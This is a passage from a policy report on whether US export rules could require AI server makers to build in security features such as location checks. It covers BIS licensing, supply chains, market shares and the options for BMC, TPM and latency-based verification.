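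This is a considerable change from 2009 and 2014, when BIS said that providing cloud computing was not itself an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under the new rule, an operator that starts serving such customers after it receives the hardware may need its own licence. Sellers cannot rely on the 25 percent content threshold when they know of a prohibited use. BIS (2026) described the rule as covering "chips and servers", and it applies to 4A090 items, .z items and chips shipped separately.

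### What licensing already allows BIS to ask for

The licence conditions in BIS's January 2026 policy on sales to China come closer to a hardware mandate than any other existing licence conditions. BIS normally presumes it will refuse a licence to send advanced accelerators to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify.

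The exporter has to show that American customers will not face delays and that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of its US sales. The customer must screen its own users to prevent unauthorised remote access. An independent laboratory must test the chips in the United States before export. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale. It may test a representative sample from each batch instead of every chip.

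The laboratory checks a chip's performance and does not check where it will end up. BIS could, however, use the same procedure to check for a security feature. The policy covers only exports from the United States. A Taiwanese company that ships H200 servers directly to China still faces a presumption of denial, as does a seller supplying a Chinese-owned data centre in a third country. The policy therefore gives sellers a reason to bring foreign-made hardware to the United States for inspection.

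A rule on software keys could help with machines that customers already own. If hardware needs a key to run, or to renew permission to run, BIS controls the key under the same ECCN as the hardware. If BIS later imposes a licence requirement on the server, the seller needs the same authorisation for any further keys. A server maker whose machines required a new key every year would have to check its customers' status each year. The rule does not cover keys that only unlock dormant functions or machines that run without a key.

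Licence conditions cannot fully replace a mandate, because they work only where an exporter needs a licence. A German company, for example, can buy a 4A090 server for its own use in Germany without one. BIS could reach that sale by requiring a licence worldwide and exempting servers that carry an approved feature. But it has just abolished a worldwide licence requirement, and sellers would probably resist another.

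### Korean accelerators in Californian and Taiwanese servers

A Korean-designed accelerator with a TPP of 5,000, made in a foundry that uses American equipment, falls under 3A090.a. A server that contains it meets the limits of 4A090.a.

A server maker in California buys the accelerator, assembles the server and exports it. The server is subject to the EAR because it is in the United States. The exporter needs a licence to send it to Malaysia, unless the buyer is a qualifying American company, but doesn't need one to send it to an ordinary German buyer. The EAR don't require the server to have a location check or any other security feature in either case.

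A duty on the server maker would add a lot here, because the Korean designer's shipment to California is neither an export nor a "reexport", which the EAR define as a shipment from one foreign country to another. BIS therefore has no export by the designer to place a condition on. The first regulated shipment is the server maker's shipment out of California, and BIS could require an approved feature before it leaves. The server maker would have to find a way to comply even if the designer refused to help.

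Suppose a Taiwanese company builds the server and sells it to a Malaysian data centre, and the server never enters the United States. It may contain little or no controlled US content, so US jurisdiction has to come from the direct product rule. The rule clearly covers the accelerator when it is shipped from Korea to Taiwan. It probably covers the server too, though that depends on how the maker designed and assembled it. If it does, the Taiwanese company has needed a US licence for this sale since November 2026, unless the buyer qualifies for the exemption.

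If the same company sells the server to a data centre in Taiwan, US law may still apply, because the EAR regulate a "transfer (in-country)", a change of end use or end user within one foreign country. An ordinary Taiwanese buyer would not need a licence at present, but a mandate could require the security feature for such sales if BIS wrote it to cover transfers as well as exports.

The server maker's duty adds less in this case than in the Californian one, because BIS already has jurisdiction over the Korean designer's shipment to Taiwan and could place a duty on the designer directly. Binding the server maker would give BIS a second company to pursue, which is useful if that company depends more heavily on American suppliers or customers than the designer does. But both companies are abroad, and although BIS can investigate and check shipments in other countries, it says it does so consistently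 with local law as far as possible. The Taiwanese government's cooperation is therefore important in practice.

### Huawei's Ascend chips and General Prohibition Ten

An American server maker offered Huawei Ascend accelerators may break US export law simply by buying them. General Prohibition Ten of the EAR bars people from buying, selling, transporting, storing, using, servicing or otherwise dealing in an item subject to the EAR if they know that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it.

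In May 2025 BIS published guidance on how this applies to advanced Chinese chips. It named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, and warned that companies had probably designed or made such chips in violation of US export controls. BIS's reasoning follows from the direct product rules, because Chinese designers probably used American design software, or a foundry used American equipment, or both. The designer's files can then be subject to the EAR when they go to the foundry, and so can the chips when they come back. Section 734.9(h) has a clause for technology that a company headquartered in China develops for producing chips.

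The guidance told buyers to confirm with their supplier that BIS had authorised both sending the production technology to the foundry and sending the finished chips back to the designer or another supplier. A company that cannot get this confirmation takes a serious legal risk if it installs the chips. BIS made an exception for companies that obtain a chip solely to test or analyse it.

Requiring a location check would add almost nothing here, because the American server maker should not be building the server at all. Companies could also mistake compliance with the mandate for permission to use the chip, so the mandate would need to state that an approved security feature does not cure an earlier violation.

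The prohibition is much weaker against the companies that would build Ascend servers in China. It legally applies to them, because it covers foreign companies dealing in items subject to the EAR, but a Chinese server maker with no American business can ignore it and could ignore a hardware mandate just as easily.

The legal position would also change if China produced an advanced accelerator without any of the American technology, software or equipment that the direct product rules cover. The chip would fall outside US jurisdiction while it stayed abroad, unless it was in a server that was subject to the EAR for some other reason. If an American company imported the chip, it would become subject to the EAR on arrival, but making it would not necessarily have violated them. A mandate on American server makers would then add something to the existing controls, although few of them are likely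 to buy Huawei chips.

### Servers that stay in the United States

If the Californian server maker sells a server containing Korean-designed accelerators to a data centre in Texas, the server is subject to the EAR because it is in the United States. But the sale is neither an export nor an in-country transfer, a term that applies only within a foreign country. The same sale between two companies in Taiwan could be a regulated transfer, so BIS has more control over a change of end user there than in Texas.

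A Taiwanese company can also ship a finished server directly to Texas without making an export or reexport under these definitions. The EAR would become relevant if someone later sent the server abroad. Even inside the United States, however, General Prohibition Ten bars a data centre from knowingly using an illegally produced Ascend chip and a seller from knowingly supplying a server for an illegal export.

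For lawful servers, a domestic duty would add more than in any other case, because existing export law requires no security feature. It would also stop smugglers from buying unmodified machines inside the country. But BIS probably could not impose the duty alone. BIS describes its main statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, as authorising it to regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Congress would need to pass a law that also covered domestic sales.

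An export-only mandate might still lead server makers to fit the feature to some domestic machines. A server maker often sells the same model at home and abroad, and may find it cheaper to fit the feature to all of them. That depends on what the feature costs and whether American customers object to it. A company could instead keep a separate domestic version without the feature, which smugglers would then prefer.

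### Export controls outside the United States

Other governments can control AI servers under their own laws. Japan, South Korea and most EU countries belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose shared control list covers fast computers. Taiwan and Malaysia are not members, but their control lists closely follow the EU's. The Wassenaar test for computers uses APP, as 4A003 does, so it can miss an AI server with little 64-bit performance.

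Malaysia went further in July 2025, when its trade ministry began to require a permit for the export, transshipment or transit of high-performance AI chips of US origin, with at least 30 days' notice to the authorities. The permit helps with diversion through Malaysian ports, but it controls movement and does not require any feature in the hardware. Because it focuses on chips of US origin, it is also a poor fit for Korean or Chinese accelerators. Taiwan instead restricted a buyer. In June 2025 it added Huawei to its own list of restricted companies, so Taiwanese exporters need a permit to supply Huawei, whatever the product's performance.

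A server maker cannot choose between these systems. BIS states that following a foreign country's law does not excuse a company from following the EAR, and following the EAR does not excuse it from following foreign law. If Taiwan adopted a hardware mandate with technical requirements different from those of the US, a Taiwanese server might have to meet both sets of requirements.

BIS has softened this overlap for some chipmaking equipment. Any amount of US content brings certain lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, under US export law when they are destined for making advanced chips. But BIS exempts a machine from this rule if the country that first exported it already lists it for export control, and it notes that Japan and the Netherlands have done so. Section 734.9(h) has no such exemption for servers. Adding one to a hardware mandate would give Taiwan and Malaysia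 a reason to adopt equivalent requirements, and their inspectors could then visit the factories.

The November 2026 rule relies more on pressure on other countries. BIS warned that those that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. These threats may persuade a government to stop obvious smuggling. Getting it to inspect servers for a particular security feature would take more detailed cooperation, including agreement on what the feature must do and who may test it.

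## Which companies build AI servers and whose chips they install

Dell, Supermicro and HPE are the server makers that a US mandate could bind most easily. Together they took 23 percent of the world's server revenue in the second quarter of 2026, while contract manufacturers that sell directly to data-centre operators took 54 percent. Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez (2026), in *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion in the Second Quarter*, give these figures for the market research company IDC:

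| Seller | Server revenue, April to June 2026 | Share | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dell | $22.2 billion | 13.4% | +165% |
| Supermicro | $10.2 billion | 6.1% | +97% |
| Lenovo | $8.4 billion | 5.1% | +100% |
| HPE | $5.9 billion | 3.5% | +46% |
| IEIT Systems (part of China's Inspur) | $4.0 billion | 2.4% | −8% |
| Contract manufacturers selling directly | $89.7 billion | 53.9% | +35% |
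| All others | $26.0 billion | 15.6% | +53% |

The table covers all servers, including those without accelerators. Servers with GPUs brought in $87.4 billion, and servers with other accelerators, such as chips that cloud companies design for themselves, brought in $27.5 billion. Together they made up 69 percent of the market.

Dividing the GPU revenue by IDC's average price of nearly $170,200 gives more than 500,000 servers in three months. Some of them hold graphics cards below the 3A090 limits, so a mandate would cover fewer, but still far more than BIS could inspect by hand. IDC also counts a server as non-accelerated if the customer adds the accelerator later. These are the machines that can fall outside the 4A090 definition, and the market figures don't show how many there are.

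### What the sales figures count

Adding a brand's sales to its manufacturer's would count some machines twice. If Foxconn builds a server for Dell, Foxconn records revenue for building it and Dell records the sale to the customer. IDC ranks the companies that sell servers, and it lists contract manufacturers in a row called "ODM Direct" (an ODM, or original design manufacturer, designs hardware as well as building it). Tom's Hardware describes the servers in this row as custom machines that the largest cloud companies order, with either off-the-shelf or custom chips.

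The companies' own results are more recent but measure different things. Dell (2026) reported $22.0 billion of revenue from AI servers in the three months to 30 October, almost four times as much as a year earlier. It also reported a backlog of AI orders worth $132.3 billion. Dell expects $78 billion of AI server revenue for the full financial year, according to CBINEWS's *戴尔科技集团公布 2027 财年第三财季财报* (2026).

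Supermicro's net sales across all products were $19.9 billion from July to September, according to secwatch.observer's *Supermicro Q1 FY27 net sales $19.9B vs $5.0B a year ago* (2026). A year earlier, AI systems built mainly around NVIDIA chips made up more than 75 percent of its revenue, according to Zacks' *AI GPU Platforms Drive 75% of SMCI's Revenues*. If that share has held, about $15 billion of those sales came from AI servers.

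HPE's AI server sales are harder to measure. Its total revenue for the quarter to October was $14.55 billion (Wheatley, 2026, *HPE's stock slides despite record revenue growth and upbeat forecast*). Servers brought in $8.8 billion of that (Faisal, 2026, *HPE Posts Its Fastest Revenue Growth on Record*), but this figure covers servers of all kinds.

Foxconn is bigger than any of them. Morningstar's *Foxconn Maintains Strong Earnings Growth on Resilient AI, Tech Hardware Demand* (2026) puts its revenue for July to September at NT$3.016 trillion. The Taiwanese news report *鴻海Q3獲利創高、EPS達5.51元！營業利益率也改善 全年展望喊上修* (黃, 2026) puts the share from cloud and networking products at 54 percent. That share is about $50 billion, but it includes network equipment and ordinary servers, and other companies sell some of the machines under their own names. Foxconn expects its shipments of AI racks to grow strongly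 again in the fourth quarter and in 2027. IDC's table does not separate Foxconn's direct sales from those of Quanta, Wistron and Wiwynn, the other large Taiwanese manufacturers.

A contract manufacturer's revenue also depends on who buys the chips. Some customers buy the accelerators themselves and supply them to the manufacturer, whose revenue then excludes the most expensive part of the server. Two manufacturers doing the same work can therefore report very different sales.

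Foxconn's operating profit was 3.83 percent of its revenue, compared with about 17 percent for the Dell division that sells servers. A contract manufacturer such as Foxconn would probably pass the cost of a security feature on to its customer, who usually decides what goes into the server.

The three US brands' combined share varies from quarter to quarter, but the longer trend is upwards. It was 16 percent in the second quarter of 2025, about 22 percent at the end of that year according to Seminara and Fernandez (2026), and 27 percent in the first quarter of 2026 according to IT-Online. One likely reason is that smaller cloud companies, government AI programmes and ordinary businesses are buying more AI servers, which Stolarski and colleagues call the quarter's notable shift. Few of these buyers design their own machines, so they tend to buy from a brand.

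Customers in the United States bought 67 percent of all servers by value, and customers in China bought 16 percent. A mandate that applied only to exports would therefore miss most new servers, unless server makers chose to fit the feature to everything they sell. But the market is growing so fast that the servers covered by the mandate would soon make up a large part of the world's servers. IDC's *Servers Market Insights* (2026) forecasts that sales will grow from about $685 billion in 2026 to $1.58 trillion in 2030.

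### From module to rack

Server manufacturers divide assembly into numbered levels. The definitions vary a little between companies, but four of the levels are useful for deciding where a duty could fall:

- Level 6: the factory has fitted a main board into a chassis, usually without processors or memory.
- Level 10: the server is complete and has passed its tests.
- Level 11: the servers are in a rack with power, cooling, cables and network switches, and the manufacturer has tested the whole rack.
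- Level 12: the manufacturer has connected several racks, loaded software and tested them as one system.

For the older eight-accelerator design, NVIDIA sells a finished board, the HGX baseboard, which carries the accelerators and the switch chips that link them. The server maker chooses the host processors, usually from Intel or AMD, and designs nearly everything else, so a company such as Supermicro has many places to add a security feature.

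Rack-scale systems leave the server maker less to design. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 connects 72 accelerators so closely that software can treat them almost as one. The rack has nine switch trays and 18 compute trays, each of which holds four accelerators and two NVIDIA Grace host processors. Server makers can still adapt the trays and the cooling, but NVIDIA supplies the boards with the accelerators and host processors already installed.

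According to IDC, servers whose host processors do not use the x86 design of Intel and AMD accounted for 44.8 percent of server revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and their sales had grown by 146 percent in a year. NVIDIA's Grace is one such processor, but Amazon and Google also make their own, so NVIDIA's racks account for only part of the growth.

NVIDIA may go further with its next generation, Vera Rubin. In November 2025, JPMorgan analysts reported that NVIDIA planned to supply complete Level 10 trays, with the processors, accelerators and cooling already installed. If so, Dell or Foxconn would receive an essentially finished server, and would mainly put trays into racks and add power, pipes and management software.

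Branded server makers would then have fewer places to add their own hardware, at least in NVIDIA machines. A mandate could still cover those machines if it applied to whichever company completes the 4A090 computer. For a Level 10 tray, that company would be NVIDIA, and one change to its design would reach every brand that uses the tray. A mandate that listed server makers by name, or covered only companies that buy accelerators from someone else, could miss NVIDIA.

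Rack assembly would still give the server maker some useful information. Dell says that it tests each complete rack before shipping and has it running within six hours of delivery. A company that does this powers on all the accelerators shortly before they ship, and its staff see where the rack ends up. It could record which accelerators are in each rack and the rack's address, even if it had designed nothing inside the tray.

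Contract manufacturers are also moving some server production closer to American customers. Foxconn has been building factories in Mexico and Texas to make AI servers for NVIDIA, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Foxconn bullish on outlook but warns about supply chain tightness* (2026). The factories in Texas are under US law, but an export rule would not cover a server shipped from Mexico to a data centre in Texas.

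### NVIDIA and AMD accelerators

Almost every large server maker outside China installs NVIDIA accelerators. Smaller cloud companies, businesses and governments mostly buy servers containing them from Dell, Supermicro, HPE or Lenovo. The largest cloud companies usually order theirs from Taiwanese manufacturers.

AMD sells through the same companies. Its Instinct accelerators are modules built to an open standard, the Open Accelerator Module (OAM), and eight fit on one board. Dell, HPE, Supermicro and Lenovo have all sold servers with them. AMD now also designs whole racks. In 2025 it bought the server maker ZT Systems, kept the engineers and sold the factories to Sanmina, an American contract manufacturer. HPE has announced that it will sell AMD's Helios rack, which holds 72 accelerators.

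Both designers are American, so for their chips a duty on the server maker would add little to what a duty on the designer could achieve, except a record of who ordered each finished machine and where it went.

### Chips that cloud companies design for themselves

Google (TPU), Amazon (Trainium), Microsoft (Maia) and Meta (MTIA) design accelerators mainly for their own data centres. The main ones far exceed the 3A090 limits. Google gives the peak speed of its Ironwood TPU as 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which makes its TPP about 36,900, more than seven times the 4,800 limit.

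When a cloud company designs its own AI chip, it also designs the server or rack, and a contract manufacturer builds it. Dell, Supermicro and HPE have little to do with these chips. Analysts link Celestica of Canada with Google's TPU servers and Wiwynn with Amazon's Trainium servers, while Quanta builds for several cloud companies. The cloud companies rarely publish full supplier lists, so the exact division of work is uncertain.

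A mandate on the three US brands would miss nearly all of these machines. The gap is growing, because revenue in IDC's category for accelerators other than GPUs more than tripled in a year. The obvious remedy is to count a company as a server maker if it orders servers built to its own design. All four cloud companies are American, and they would find it easier to comply than anyone else because each controls the chip, the firmware, the server and usually the building.

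The rule would need to define the exporter carefully. When Google ships a TPU rack from the United States to its own data centre in Finland, the shipment is an export even though nobody has sold anything. If a manufacturer in Taiwan ships the rack directly to Finland, US jurisdiction depends on the direct product rule. Placing the legal duty on Google would avoid much of that uncertainty, because the US government can penalise Google wherever the rack was built.

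TPUs are no longer only for Google's own use. In December 2025 the American chip company Broadcom, which helps Google develop them, said that the AI company Anthropic had ordered $21 billion worth of Ironwood TPU racks. Broadcom sells the finished racks in this case, though it is not usually thought of as a server maker. A mandate would cover such sales only if it defined server makers by what they supply.

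### Designers in allied countries and start-ups

South Korea has two well-known designers of data-centre accelerators, Rebellions and FuriosaAI. Both make chips for running trained AI models. Their best-known early customers are Korean, including the telecoms company KT for Rebellions and LG's AI laboratory for FuriosaAI.

Newer chips from Rebellions and FuriosaAI can fall under 3A090. Rebellions advertises about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second for its Rebel-Quad, a TPP of 16,000, which puts it in the same class as an H100. FuriosaAI's RNGD chip can perform 512 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 4,096, below the 4,800 limit. But its die measures roughly 650 square millimetres, which gives a performance density of about 6.3 and puts the chip in 3A090.a. With a die of 700 square millimetres, the density would be 5.85 and the chip would fall into the less restricted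 3A090.b.

RNGD and several other start-ups' chips come as cards that fit a standard expansion slot. A US brand can therefore easily sell a server with the cards installed, and a customer can just as easily buy an ordinary server and add them.

Dell provides at least one clear example of a US brand selling a foreign designer's accelerator. In 2019 it offered its DSS 8440 server with eight cards from Graphcore, a British company that the Japanese group SoftBank has since bought. Dell, HPE and Supermicro have also sold servers with Gaudi accelerators. An Israeli start-up, Habana Labs, developed the Gaudi, but Intel bought Habana in 2019, so the US government already has jurisdiction over the designer. There is much less public evidence that the three brands have sold Korean accelerators.

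Other start-ups build their own servers. Tenstorrent, which began in Canada and is now based in California, sells cards and a server called Galaxy that holds 32 of its chips. Cerebras, also based in California, makes a single accelerator from most of a silicon wafer and has to build a special machine to power and cool it. If the mandate applied to anyone who assembles a 4A090 computer, it would cover both companies, although the US can already regulate them as American chip designers.

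Binding a US server maker could help most with chips from foreign designers, since BIS would not need the designers' cooperation. But the number of servers with these chips is probably small compared with NVIDIA's output, and a Korean company selling to a Korean data centre does not need an American server maker. Binding server makers would therefore mainly be a precaution in case these chips later sell widely.

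### Chinese accelerators and the companies that install them

Huawei designs the Ascend accelerators, the Kunpeng host processors that often accompany them, and complete servers and racks under the Atlas name. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend 910C chips. Each chip performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or a TPP of roughly 12,500, so an Ascend server easily meets the description in 4A090. Huawei also supplies boards and modules to Chinese partners, such as Digital China and Powerleader, which sell Ascend servers under their own brands.

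Cambricon, the best known of the other Chinese designers, sells cards, modules and complete clusters. Chinese server makers such as Inspur and Sugon have built servers with its accelerators. Hygon's accelerators are closely tied to Sugon, one of its main shareholders. Alibaba and Baidu design their own chips and use them in their own data centres, much as Google does. Several of the smaller designers follow the OAM standard, which makes it easier for a server maker to replace one company's modules with another's.

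Nearly all of these servers stay in China, though Huawei has tried to sell Ascend systems in Southeast Asia and the Middle East. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project that would use 3,000 Ascend chips, and the government soon distanced itself from the announcement. Even if such projects go ahead, Huawei or a Chinese partner would normally supply the servers.

There is no well-documented case of Dell, HPE or Supermicro selling a server with an Ascend or Cambricon accelerator. Since BIS's May 2025 guidance, an American company that installed an Ascend chip would also risk breaking General Prohibition Ten. The closest connection is HPE's minority stake in H3C, a Chinese server maker that also works with Chinese accelerators. HPE could not simply order H3C to change its servers even when it owned 49 percent, and it lost influence in 2024 when it sold 30 percentage points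 to H3C's Chinese majority owner.

BIS has put several of the Chinese server makers on its Entity List. Exporters need a licence to supply organisations on the list with items subject to the EAR. The table shows the position at the end of 2025.

| Server maker | Entity List status |
|---|---|
| Huawei | Listed in May 2019 |
| Sugon | Listed in June 2019 |
| Inspur and IEIT Systems | Inspur Group listed in March 2023; IEIT and other subsidiaries in March 2025 |
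| H3C | A chip subsidiary listed in November 2021; the server business not listed |
| xFusion, which took over Huawei's Intel-based servers in 2021 | Not listed |
| Lenovo | Not listed |

A listing restricts what American companies may supply to the server maker. It does not regulate how the server maker builds its machines or stop customers in third countries from buying them. It also removes much of the US government's leverage. BIS could threaten to cut off an unlisted company's American parts unless it fits a security feature, but Huawei has already lost most of its legal access to those parts. A listed company would have reason to comply only if BIS offered to restore some of that access, which would defeat the purpose of the listing.

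IEIT still sold $4.0 billion of servers in the second quarter of 2026, more than a year after BIS listed it, but its revenue fell by 8 percent over the year while the Chinese market grew by 43 percent. Huawei, H3C and xFusion are not among IDC's top five, so each must have sold less than IEIT by IDC's count.

Lenovo is incorporated in Hong Kong, has its main offices in Beijing and North Carolina, and sells NVIDIA servers around the world. Caixin's *四家服务器厂商营收齐增 戴尔AI服务器在手订单超1300亿美元* (2026) reports that Lenovo's total revenue rose 47.8 percent in the latest quarter. Lenovo has a large American business to lose, so a mandate would have real force over it, at least outside China. Its sales of servers with Chinese chips to Chinese customers would be much harder to influence.

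### How much computing power passes through the US brands

The three brands' 23 percent share of all server revenue is a poor measure of their share of AI computing power, because much of that revenue comes from ordinary servers. A better estimate is their AI server revenue divided by the $114.9 billion in revenue from all accelerated servers in the second quarter of 2026.

AI servers made up 59 percent of Dell's server and networking revenue in the quarter to October. Applying that share to the $22.2 billion IDC lists for Dell gives about $13.2 billion. For Supermicro, 75 percent of $10.2 billion is about $7.6 billion. HPE's AI revenue is between zero and the $5.9 billion it earned from servers. The three companies' AI revenue therefore totals between $20.8 billion and $26.7 billion, or 18 to 23 percent of revenue from accelerated servers. Even if every server they sold had been an AI server,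 their share would have been only 33 percent.

Dell, Supermicro and HPE probably have a somewhat lower share of computing power. A cloud company that designs its own accelerator does not pay NVIDIA's profit margin, so it gets more computing power for each dollar that IDC counts. If servers with in-house and other non-GPU chips provide twice as much computing power per dollar as GPU servers, the three companies' share falls to 15–19 percent. Probably a little under a fifth of new AI computing power passes through them. The share could easily be a few percentage points higher or lower, because the calculation uses Dell's product mix from a later quarter and Supermicro's from a year earlier.

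Adding the contract manufacturers would matter much more than refining this estimate. The three brands and the contract manufacturers' direct sales together account for 77 percent of server revenue. Some of those direct sales go to Chinese cloud companies, so a mandate could not reach all of them. But most of the largest customers are American, and Congress could bind them as the companies that specify the servers.

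The table below matches each group of chips to the companies that usually build servers with those chips. "Reach" means the US government could realistically make the company comply, which is a stricter test than whether the EAR legally apply to it.

| Chip group | Usual server maker | Maker's home country | Would a US duty on server makers reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA and AMD, branded servers | Dell, Supermicro, HPE | United States | Yes |
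| NVIDIA and AMD, branded servers | Lenovo | China (Hong Kong), with a large US business | Mostly, outside China |
| NVIDIA and AMD, servers for large cloud companies | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Wiwynn | Taiwan | Partly; more fully if it also binds the US customer |
| Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta chips | Celestica, Quanta, Wiwynn and others | Canada, Taiwan | Yes, if the cloud company counts as the server maker |
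| US start-ups such as Cerebras and Tenstorrent | Often the designer itself | United States | Yes |
| Rebellions, FuriosaAI and other allied designers | The designer or a local company; occasionally a US brand | South Korea and others | Yes through a US brand; otherwise uncertain |
| Huawei Ascend | Huawei and its Chinese partners | China | No, in practice |
| Cambricon, Hygon and other Chinese chips | Inspur, Sugon, H3C and others | China | No, in practice |

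## What a server maker can build in without the chip designer

A server maker cannot read an accelerator's secret keys or change its firmware. In a conventional eight-accelerator server, though, it chooses most of the parts around the accelerators and writes some of the software that manages them. Those parts can give the machine an identity, report what is inside it, show roughly where it is and stop it from starting. But they are all part of the server, so they have no effect on an accelerator once someone removes it.

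### The parts and who controls them

| Part | Who controls it | What it could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Baseboard management controller (BMC) | The server maker, or the cloud company that specified the server | Inventory reports, replies to location checks, remote shutdown |
| Hardware root of trust | The server maker and its chip supplier | Refusal to start if someone has altered the server's firmware |
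| Trusted Platform Module (TPM) | A specialist chip company makes it; the server maker installs and registers it | An identity that is hard to copy |
| Host processor | Intel, AMD, NVIDIA or a cloud company | Proof of which software is running |
| Host firmware | The server maker | A list of installed cards; refusal to activate some of them |
| Network card | Its supplier, often NVIDIA or Broadcom | Fast replies to location checks; blocking traffic |
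| Power supply | The server maker and its supplier | Power readings; cutting the power |
| Enclosure | The server maker | Evidence that someone has opened the machine |

Most of what a server maker could add would run on the baseboard management controller (BMC). The BMC usually has its own network port, and it keeps running while the rest of the server is off, as long as the machine has power. Administrators already use it to read temperatures and serial numbers and to restart servers remotely. Dell, HPE and Supermicro supply the BMC firmware for their own servers. They could therefore add an inventory report or a location check, even to machines they sold years ago, through an update that the owner would have to install.

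*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) goes further and suggests replacing the BMC with a purpose-built version. The design, known as flexHEG, combines a tamper-resistant enclosure with a processor that monitors how an accelerator is used. The server maker could install this processor in place of the BMC or the network card, or in a spare expansion slot.

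The accuracy of a BMC's inventory depends on the data the BMC receives. On NVIDIA's eight-accelerator board, a separate NVIDIA controller sits between the BMC and the accelerators, and the BMC largely relays that controller's data. Outside companies can help with the rest of the machine. For example, the security company Eclypsium sells software that lists a GPU server's components and compares their firmware with a database of known-good versions.

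The hardware root of trust is a small chip, or part of one, that starts before anything else. It checks that the BMC and host firmware carry the right signature, and keeps the server from starting if they don't. This would make it much harder for an owner to swap in firmware without the required feature. The check does not cover the accelerator's firmware, which only the chip designer can sign.

A TPM holds a private key that ordinary software cannot read, and uses it to sign statements. The server maker can issue a certificate listing the parts its factory installed alongside a particular TPM, as Dell and HPE already do. An auditor can later compare the list with what the machine reports. On many servers the TPM is a small plug-in module, so a mandate would have to require the maker to attach it permanently to the board. The mandate would also need a minimum standard for these parts. *Hardware-Enabled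 Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) reviews existing security standards as groundwork for one.

Host processors from Intel and AMD have a protected mode that can prove to an outsider which software is running. Petrie and Aarne consider software on the host processor the most straightforward option for a third party. Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are using this approach to build credible records of how developers trained a model. The approach relies on the processor company's keys, which would be a problem for a server built around Huawei's Kunpeng processor but isn't when the company is American.

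The host firmware finds every card in the machine at startup and can leave some of them inactive. This partly addresses the problem of servers that ship without accelerators. A server maker could program an empty eight-slot machine to activate only accelerators that the customer has registered. The maker would then have to update the firmware for each new accelerator model, and customers would dislike having to ask the maker.

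A stricter version would tie startup to location. A supplier of security processors, quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, describes making authenticated network timing part of the boot process. Servers can run for months without a restart, so they would need to repeat the check while running. They would also need a grace period for network failures, or a broken cable could leave a lawful data centre unable to start its servers. But a diverted server could run until that grace period ended.

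The network card could reply to a location check faster than most other parts. It could also block traffic, which would make a server much less useful for training large models across many machines. Petrie and Aarne consider modifying the card a promising way to monitor an accelerator, partly because third parties might be able to do it on their own. Modifying the card would have less effect in an NVL72 rack, where accelerators exchange data over NVIDIA's own links instead of through the network card. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes leaving the server unchanged and recording traffic with taps on the data centre's network cables. Separate equipment would then check samples of that traffic.

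Power readings are a crude check on the inventory. Eight accelerators that use 700 watts each need 5.6 kilowatts at full load. If a server supposedly contains them but never draws more than one kilowatt, they may be idle or missing. Most server cases can also have a switch that records when somebody opens the lid. Technicians open servers for routine repairs, so the record is useful only if someone compares it with the repair log.

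### Running a location check from the server

The timing checks proposed for accelerators can also run from a BMC. IAPS describes a procedure for chips that a server maker could adapt as follows:

1. At the factory, the server maker creates a private key inside the BMC or TPM. It records the matching public key, the server's serial number and the intended address.
2. The customer sets its firewall to allow connections to the landmark servers.
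3. The BMC contacts a landmark, which sends it a random challenge. The BMC signs the challenge to prove which machine it is.
4. Over the same encrypted connection, the landmark sends about 20 short messages and times the replies. It keeps the fastest, because congestion can only make a reply slower.
5. Other landmarks do the same. Each one draws a circle on the map, and the machine has to be where the circles overlap.

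If the fastest round trip takes time *t* and the signal travels at speed *v*, the distance *d* from the landmark satisfies

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so if a reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the query was sent, the machine is within 1,000 kilometres of the sender. To cover radio links as well, the calculation has to use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 kilometres per second, which raises the limit to 1,500 kilometres.

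The machine also takes time to process the message, and each millisecond it spends adds 100 kilometres to the fibre bound. The landmark can correct for this if it knows the shortest time *p* in which the machine could possibly answer:

*d* ≤ *v* × (*t* − *p*) / 2

If *p* is 4 milliseconds, the 10-millisecond reply gives 600 kilometres. But if the machine can answer in 1 millisecond, the correct figure is 900 kilometres and the landmark's circle is too small. A cautious operator therefore subtracts little or nothing for processing time and tries to keep that time short. The signature comes before the timed messages because a TPM can take a tenth of a second to sign something, and including that in the measurement would add 10,000 kilometres to the bound.

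The amount of delay that can be tolerated depends on the country. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a landmark in Singapore that gets a reply within 15 milliseconds can rule out a data centre in China. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point, and light in fibre can cross that distance and return in 1.3 milliseconds. IAPS recommends particularly dense landmarks there.

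Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measured how well such checks can work on rented machines. For a server with an NVIDIA B200, they used 169 devices from RIPE Atlas, a public network for measuring internet connections. After they discarded one device that had reported a physically impossible time, the others placed the server within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. The nearest device got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which gives a circle of radius 79 kilometres. A server with an older V100 had no landmark that close, and the result was 270 kilometres. In another test, they timed replies from 30 distant landmarks for a machine in Sofia. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 kilometres, and they could not exclude Reykjavik.

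The differences came mainly from where the landmarks were, which a server maker can improve without changing the server. IAPS cites studies that achieved an accuracy of about 100 kilometres with 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States. CSET puts the best achievable accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

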